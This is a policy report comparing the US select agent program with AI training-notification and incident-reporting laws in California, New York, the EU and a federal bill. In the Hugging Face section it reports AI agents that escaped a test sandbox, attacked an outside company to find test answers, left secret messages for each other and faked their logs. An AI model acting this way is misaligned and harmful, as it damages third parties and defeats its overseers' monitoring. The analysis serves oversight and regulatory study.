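This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ in American laws and bills. Meta would have crossed the European threshold about a quarter of the way through training. It would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American one with the same model. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance, so it usually knows months ahead whether a run will cross a threshold.

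The formula needs care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a common design. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token takes roughly as much compute per token as training an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model.

### The 2023 order and the Commerce Department's rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

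On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone else in the United States. They would have had to notify Commerce if they planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and to report acquiring a computing cluster (a set of machines joined by a fast network) with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, even if they had no plans to train anything on it.

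A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip at the time. At 40% of its theoretical maximum, a realistic rate for training, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

Notices were due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and had to cover anything planned for the following six months. Commerce would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. They had to cover:

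- the training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them.

Companies could continue training while they answered. After a notice, a company with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

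Because reports were due quarterly, a company that decided on a training run in late July and finished it in September could have first reported it in October. Few developers could plan so large a run that quickly, so companies would probably have reported most runs in advance under the six-month horizon.

Commerce thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it estimated that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on paperwork, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Commerce intended to cover those models in a separate survey.

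The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule. The January 2024 survey produced reports, but Commerce treats such answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

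### The European Union's two-week notice

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the European market, wherever the company is based. This duty has applied since August 2025.

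The phrase about learning that the condition will be met can make notification due much earlier. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. On that reading, a company planning a run like Meta's should notify the Commission when it commits to the plan, before training begins.

The notice need only include the information that shows the model meets the condition. The provider may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter category. The Commission publishes a list of the models in that category. Article 52 sets no schedule for updating a notice, but providers must separately keep technical documentation up to date, including the compute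 they used, and hand it over on request.

The law is less clear about a model that a company trains outside Europe and keeps for its own use, because the duties depend on placing a model on the European market. Such a model might be the company's most capable.

### Registration in New York and in the FRONTIER bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous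 calendar year.

Only large developers must register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, under the registration section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement must give the company's names, the addresses of its head office and New York offices, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model is transferred. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed.

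None of the items the law requires in the statement concerns a training run. Once a company has registered, it could start several new runs without changing its statement, whereas a plague laboratory needs approval to move its work to another room. The office that runs the register can ask for more information than the law lists, so the statement may become more useful.

New York opened its online registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

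The act also requires large developers to send the office a summary, every three months or on another agreed schedule, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state may learn more from these summaries, which could alert officials to a powerful model before its release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires similar summaries but has no register. Developers must also publish a report when they release a model, but by then the model is already public.

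Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train a frontier model without registering. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would narrow this gap. The House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a developer above 10²⁶ operations to register if, over the previous three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with no revenue would still be exempt.

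The bill's disclosure statement is nearly identical to New York's, but it would go to the Commerce Department and need renewal every year. Registration would begin a year after the bill became law. A company that qualified later would have 90 days to file, which is long enough to complete a 10²⁶ training run on the kind of cluster Commerce had in mind in 2024. The bill also includes quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

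LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. Like the biosafety bills that followed Reedley, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 2027. In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would let regulators examine more closely how companies develop their models and might limit the companies' use of computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

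### Voluntary access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, the federal government asks developers to share certain new models with it up to 30 days before they give other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

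Access to a model is much more useful to officials than a form, because they can test what the model does. But it comes after training has finished, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which models qualify. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* lists classified benchmarking of AI models among the order's measures, and a company's competitors and the public would not see the results.

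The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis that October described the overall result as, in practice, a licensing system.

OpenAI has proposed compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. A regulator with that power and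 no deadline can cause long delays, as the laboratories that applied to the select agent program in 2019 found.

### How the AI notices compare with Form 1

| Notice | Who gives it | What it contains | When | Recipient | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1, for select agents | Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent, with some exemptions | The facility, agents, people, work and rooms, plus three safety and security plans | Before possession, and the applicant must wait for approval | CDC or APHIS | Prior approval for most changes |
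| Commerce rule (proposed 2024, abandoned) | Anyone planning a run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a very large cluster | Planned runs and clusters, then answers on security, weights and tests | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Commerce Department | Every quarter |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing it will | European Commission | No fixed schedule |
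| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenues over $500 million | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | State office | Every two years and after material changes |
| FRONTIER bill (pending) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that pass tests of revenue and spending | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Within 90 days of qualifying, starting a year after enactment | Commerce Department | Every year and after material changes |
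| June 2026 order (voluntary) | Developers of certain advanced models | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before other partners | Federal government | Applies to each new model |

The Commerce Department's abandoned rule came closest to the select agent program's Form 1, because it would have linked a company to a particular training run and required it to report who held the resulting weights. No American law now in force, or due to take effect in January, requires a developer to notify a government before starting a training run.

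Form 1 is the only one of these notices that makes the applicant wait for permission. New York bans developing a model without a current statement. This is registration in the everyday sense rather than a licence, because the section gives the state no grounds for refusing a complete statement from a company that has paid its share of the costs.

### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold has some of the practical advantages of the select agent list. A developer can usually tell before training whether a rule applies, and can prove from its records afterwards whether it did. The National Research Council thought that regulators could not reliably predict from a genetic sequence whether an unfamiliar organism would be dangerous. A compute threshold avoids the same problem with AI because it doesn't require them to predict how dangerous a model will be. It also exempts almost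 all developers, since very few companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

A compute threshold weakens over time because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in September 2024, when Commerce proposed its rule, would take only about a tenth as much compute by December 2026, well below the American threshold.

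The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of five to 14 months for each halving. The same model would need about a quarter of the original compute at the slow end of that range and about a fortieth at the fast end. Either way, a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the capability it covered when legislators chose it. The most advanced models may remain above the threshold because leading companies also spend more each year, but models from companies a year or two behind may fall below it.

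Computation after training also weakens the threshold. Many models now produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model the size of Meta's, a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The longer answer may be much better, but none of the extra computation counts towards the model's training total.

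The laws deal better with computation that changes the model. After the main run, developers often continue training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The simple formula leaves this out, but the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill count both it and fine-tuning toward the total. Commerce's rule applied to "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, so a company might have argued that two successive runs, each just below that threshold, were separate.

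A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability for much less compute. The EU's preamble counts the compute used to produce artificial training data. The American definitions do not mention it, so a developer could plausibly leave it out of the total.

The FRONTIER bill would let Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it. Officials would have to review the threshold every two years and consider efficiency gains, which are usually a reason to lower it. Wells and colleagues complained that it is easier to add agents to the select agent list than to remove them. The bill has the opposite fault, because officials could release companies from the rules but could not extend the rules to smaller runs that had become dangerous.

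The European Commission has more freedom because it can change the threshold. It can also put a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the stricter category based on other evidence, such as the model's abilities or number of users. This makes the law less predictable for developers, but it avoids relying entirely on a measure that becomes less meaningful over time. A crude trigger does less harm in New York's register, which requires only a few company details, because registering unnecessarily is a small burden.

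### How an unreported run might be noticed

A company that hides a training run will not appear on a register, but a large run leaves more traces than stored vials of a select agent.

Hardware is the most obvious trace of a large training run. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. A company cannot easily hide that much electricity use from its power supplier, or the building and its cooling plant from satellites. Chip makers also know where they send large orders. Commerce's rule would have used this visibility by requiring owners to report clusters separately from training runs, so officials could have asked why a company with a reported cluster had reported no runs.

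These signs show that somebody could carry out a large run, but not that anybody has. A data centre that runs models for millions of users looks much the same from outside as one that trains them. A company can also make a run harder to detect by training more slowly on fewer chips. At 40% of their maximum rate, 16,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in about six months while drawing only about 11 megawatts, and a cluster that size would have been far below Commerce's reporting threshold. Newer chips reduce the number needed.

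A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The rule would not have covered companies that train models in their own data centres, as several of the largest developers do.

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can sometimes estimate its training compute from the published size and amount of data, as with Meta's model. Commerce cited a count of large models by the research group Epoch AI when it judged that its threshold exceeded virtually every model in use in 2024. But the reports that New York requires at release do not have to include the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. Without those figures, outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the model's performance, which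 is a poor guide to compute because of the same efficiency gains that undermine the threshold. They have even less evidence if the company never releases the model.

Company accounts might help enforce registration under the FRONTIER bill, because $1 billion of spending on AI is hard to hide from auditors and investors. The accounts would show that a company ought to register, but not what it had trained.

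A notification system also needs someone who can follow up suspicions. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the stricter category, and the Commission can put the model there without a notice from the provider. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows inspections of companies' records and premises. Commerce could perhaps have used that power to check the notices, but its proposed rule included no inspection program like the one for select agent laboratories.

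Employees would probably be the best source of information about undeclared runs. A frontier run involves many engineers, and some of them would know both how much compute it used and whether the company had registered. New York must set up a channel for reports from the public, but it covers only critical safety incidents, which do not include a failure to register. An engineer who wanted to report an undeclared run would need another route, such as the attorney general's new unit.

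## AI incident reports compared with release reports

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. That definition rarely requires a developer to report anything until somebody is hurt, whereas the select agent program requires a laboratory to report a needlestick even if nobody becomes ill.

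### What developers must report, and how quickly

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting section, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

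Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies the model weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
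- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The reporting period also starts earlier than California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a New York developer must report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires a report only when one definitely has. Suppose a developer finds suspicious entries in its logs on 1 June and confirms on 20 June that a model caused an injury. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report is due on 4 June and the California report on 5 July. New York's earlier start accounts for 19 of the 31 days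 between those dates, and its shorter reporting period accounts for the other 12.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models in its stricter category to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code sets reporting deadlines by severity. A signatory has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Meta declined to sign the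 code in July 2025.

The pending FRONTIER bill has the same four incident categories as the state laws but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Under the House of Representatives text, developers would have to report unauthorised access to the weights or "loss of control" of a model even if no injury resulted. They would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent danger to life. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

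| Question | Select agent rules | California and New York | EU Act and code | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | No | Yes, unless a model deceives its developer | Yes, except for serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Only in one of the four categories |
| Do near misses count? | Yes, if someone was exposed or the agent escaped its primary barriers | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Not by themselves | Yes, if the developer lost control of the model |
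| Does theft count by itself? | Yes, even if someone recovers the agent | No, only if death or injury follows | Yes, under the code | Yes |
| Must anyone besides the developer or registered laboratory report? | Yes, anyone who has the agent | No | No | Yes, the verifiers of the largest developers |

The state laws are weakest on stolen weights. A thief who copies them can run the model anywhere, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Any harm may come months later, and investigators may never connect it with the theft. If reporting waits for an injury, the government may hear about the theft too late to act. A developer would have good reasons to call the FBI anyway, since the weights are among its most valuable property. But it might also fear for its share price, and the state definition does not require it to tell anyone.

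Even an unregistered hospital must report an exposure to a select agent, but with AI only the developer has to report. In California, a cloud company that stores the weights or a business that an AI agent attacks can report voluntarily. The FRONTIER bill would go slightly further. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that organisation would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model.

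### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

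OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

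Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena had already examined that category in July, one condition at a time. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but nothing public at the time showed whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law excludes the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition, materially increased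 catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet because the attack did little financial damage and injured nobody.

Evidence on the first condition became much stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack. They found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear way to subvert a developer's monitoring. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The third condition remains debatable, but hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody had ordered is at least some evidence of increased risk. The case for a mandatory report is therefore better than it looked when Snow testified.

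Under select agent rules, the equivalent event would clearly be a release: plague bacteria getting out of a laboratory and into a neighbouring company's offices, even if nobody there fell ill. The FRONTIER bill would probably have covered the OpenAI incident as a loss of control, but the bill does not define that phrase, and a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

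### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and California has not published how many incident reports it has received. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal run by the Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office's first anonymised summary is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027. In August, the state's page for that summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed.

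The summary may contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models at Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the state's reading of the threshold is right, developers could lawfully have left most of these incidents out of their reports.

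Enforcement has also been limited. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but the state has announced no penalties under SB 53. The advocacy group ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The state has no equivalent of the inspectors who visit select agent laboratories and read their records, so it would struggle to tell whether a developer that reports no incidents has had any.

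A report under SB 53 would not give officials much information either. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's law requires the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Even a laboratory's first notice of a release must include much more, such as the number of people exposed. Free-text statements could also be hard to search, as the select agent program's reports of failed inactivation were before its form had a category for them.

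Supporters of California's SB 53 saw it as a first step towards better evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while public bodies check their claims. They say the state must still decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and needs to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. The governor's November recommendations include expanding incident reporting and letting the state order a shutdown in an emergency.

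### What companies share voluntarily

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information with each other: vulnerabilities in models, such as ways of bypassing their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their monitoring or tests.

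The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the first year's results "promising" and says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gives no examples or count of exchanges, so outsiders cannot check this. The claim is plausible, since a company that learns how someone defeated a rival's safeguards can test its own against the same method. Governments do not yet receive this information through the forum, which is still exploring how to share it with them, but individual companies can brief officials separately.

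Companies have also disclosed incidents publicly. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack although it was not clearly required to, told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement, and let METR and Redwood investigate. It deserves credit, because a company that had kept quiet would have attracted much less criticism. But OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It limited the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A Canadian laboratory would have to address much of what this investigation left out in its follow-up report.

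In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he is not a neutral judge. OpenAI's change of position suggests that at least one developer no longer thinks the existing duties are enough.

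### Broad or narrow definitions

The Frontier Model Forum argues for narrow definitions of a reportable incident, tied to specific thresholds or types of harm. If the law required developers to report every anomaly, officials might miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. Vague terms would also lead companies to report different things, making the figures hard to compare. The forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Its member companies would have to file the reports, so they have an obvious interest in narrow definitions, but the argument is reasonable.

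Arnold and Llerena reply that the existing definitions are self-defeating. A developer has to report a deceptive model only if the incident shows increased catastrophic risk, but officials often need a detailed report to judge whether it does. If only mass casualties trigger a report, the government will learn no more than it could have read in the news. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of weight theft and loss of control even when no harm follows, along with other events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or expose failures of safety or security.

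The volume of AI incident reports need not be a problem, but it would depend heavily on what counted as an incident. The Commerce Department expected its abandoned notification rule to cover no more than 15 companies. If each filed one report a month, the total would be at most 180 a year, fewer than the 282 reports of losses and releases that the select agent program received in 2024. But METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a law that covered every such attempt could produce thousands of reports from a single company.

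The forum's worry about inconsistency is harder to answer. Whether an event was "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected, so a company could avoid reporting it by saying it had foreseen the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator refine the categories through rules as it learned which incidents mattered. Under the FRONTIER bill, Commerce could require more information in each report but could not change the four categories, which would be fixed in the law.

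### Speed, secrecy and recipients

The forum also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis. A company that must explain the cause of an incident within three days will either guess or take engineers away from stopping the damage. This is a good objection to requiring a full report within 72 hours, but not to requiring a brief notice. Laboratories notify the CDC immediately and then have seven days to submit Form 3. The EU code similarly asks for updates after the first report. California does not require a follow-up. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", so the state may never receive a full account if the first report is incomplete.

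Arnold and Llerena accept the forum's point for most incidents. They would allow slower reporting even for events like the Hugging Face attack, as long as a fuller account followed. But their discussion of software flaws suggests a reason for faster notice in some cases. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that other companies may also have been using. An early warning would help those companies only if the office that received it could assess the flaw and contact them quickly, and the forum points out that requiring reports does not create that ability.

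Confidentiality is also disputed. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the annual summary must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies are likely to report more candidly if their reports are confidential, and publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. A small watchdog group exposed Texas A&M's unreported infections by requesting the university's records. A similar group could not demand records from a private AI company, and the exemption would keep it from getting the state's copies.

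Incident reports are also hard to anonymise when there are so few developers. A summary describing a model's escape from a hacking test into another company's database would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. Officials may respond by publishing only totals, which is roughly what the select agent program does. Arnold and Llerena favour confidentiality for commercial secrets but want more public discussion of incidents. They argue that researchers outside government, including employees of rival companies, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed the flaw would address most of the security objection.

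From January, a developer may have to report a single incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, on different deadlines. Developers can fairly complain about the duplication. California's law already partly addresses it by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. The FRONTIER bill would replace the state duties with a single report to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies.

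A single recipient of incident reports is efficient only if it is competent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". If that proved right, the states could not fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing their own incident-reporting duties. Arnold and Llerena worry instead about the present arrangement, in which useful information could sit in a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to act on it. They note that some state laws limit officials' ability to share companies' assessments of internal use, even though the federal government would usually have to handle a threat to national security. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to federal agencies but does not require it to.

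### Protection for whistleblowers

If a regulator cannot inspect a company, employees may be its only source of information about incidents the company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The law now covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs training jobs, or a contractor who notices strange activity in the logs, may not qualify.

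California already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but this only partly makes up for the narrower text, because so few incidents are reportable. If the state was right that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would not have violated SB 53 by staying silent, and an engineer outside the safety team who disclosed the attack might have needed to identify some other violation to be protected.

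The law could protect disclosures to the government but not to the press, to address the objection companies may raise that wider protection would encourage leaks of trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 already keeps covered employees' reports out of the public records. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, according to CSIS, although New York's general labour law protects some disclosures of danger to the public. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER bill does not mention whistleblower protection either. An employee could report an incident to Commerce through the bill's confidential channel for the public, but would have to rely on other laws for protection against being fired for it.

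## Which features could carry over to AI

Several authors have looked to older industries for ways to fill the gaps in AI law. A few have picked the select agent program, but they disagree about what kind of rule it supports.

### Who has drawn the parallel

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cites the program as a rare case in which American law requires approval during development. Most licensing begins when a product goes on sale. The paper's other example is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

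Later that year, *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya 2023) examined the program at length and concluded that it is a good precedent for licensing AI development. The paper cites the program's ten suspensions and revocations up to 2016, when it had about 300 registered entities, and interviews with three former CDC officials, who all thought registration was effective. Neither is strong evidence. The sanctions show that the program would act on what it found, but not how many accidents it prevented. The former officials may favor a system they helped to run, although one now works at a laboratory that the program inspects.

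The figures on restricted experiments are more persuasive. From 2014 to 2021 the program received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. It decided that 20 needed it, and refused eight of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control. The program therefore stopped specific, risky work, though only nine institutions had proposed or conducted such experiments.

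*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the select agent program, along with national registers of drugs and nuclear materials, to support a much lighter system. It proposes a register of frontier models with no licensing or mandatory standards. Before releasing a model, a developer would enter its size, training compute, data, security measures and test results. The developer would then confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

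McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now because safety standards for AI are immature, so a regulator would be enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood well. The argument is reasonable, but the select agent program is an odd example to pair with it, since the program's register is accurate partly because it is also a licence and inspectors check the entries. Without those checks, a regulator would need another way to make developers report accurately. McKernon and colleagues suggest fines based on turnover and a rule that business customers may use only registered models. The second idea resembles the rule against supplying plague to an unregistered laboratory, but it would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

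*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats notification and licensing as stages. Developers would first tell the government about planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as scientists do for some high-risk biological experiments. American rules on pathogens also grew in stages, but each stage followed a frightening event. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that strict rules on AI development might also have to wait for a "warning shot".

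*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an incident reporting system for AI that borrows from nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences. Its model for inspections is the select agent program, whose inspectors can enter a laboratory without warning and read its records. Its 24-hour deadline resembles the National Institutes of Health's rules on genetic engineering, which give laboratories a day to report an organism's escape. Ortega justifies each part of the proposal by showing that a similar rule exists in another industry where an accident or attack could kill thousands. These precedents are good evidence that a government can run such rules, but weak evidence that the rules work. For example, select agent inspectors could enter Dugway without warning throughout the years when it was shipping live anthrax.

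*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, compares seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest of its four options for AI closely resembles the process for getting a select agent certificate. A developer would register its model, receive a risk tier, submit a security plan, and go through review, approval and inspection. The study rates this option highest for security and compliance and worst for the burden on industry. It leaves the choice to policymakers because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

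GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* borrows most directly from the program. It proposes a central register of incidents and near misses involving AI in biology, building on the program's existing reports. An easy first step would be to add an AI category to Form 3, as the program did for failed inactivation.

### What the critics say

*Transforming American Biosecurity*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the program as an example of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. The federation argues that the program's short list of agents affects how scientists who work on anything else think about risk.

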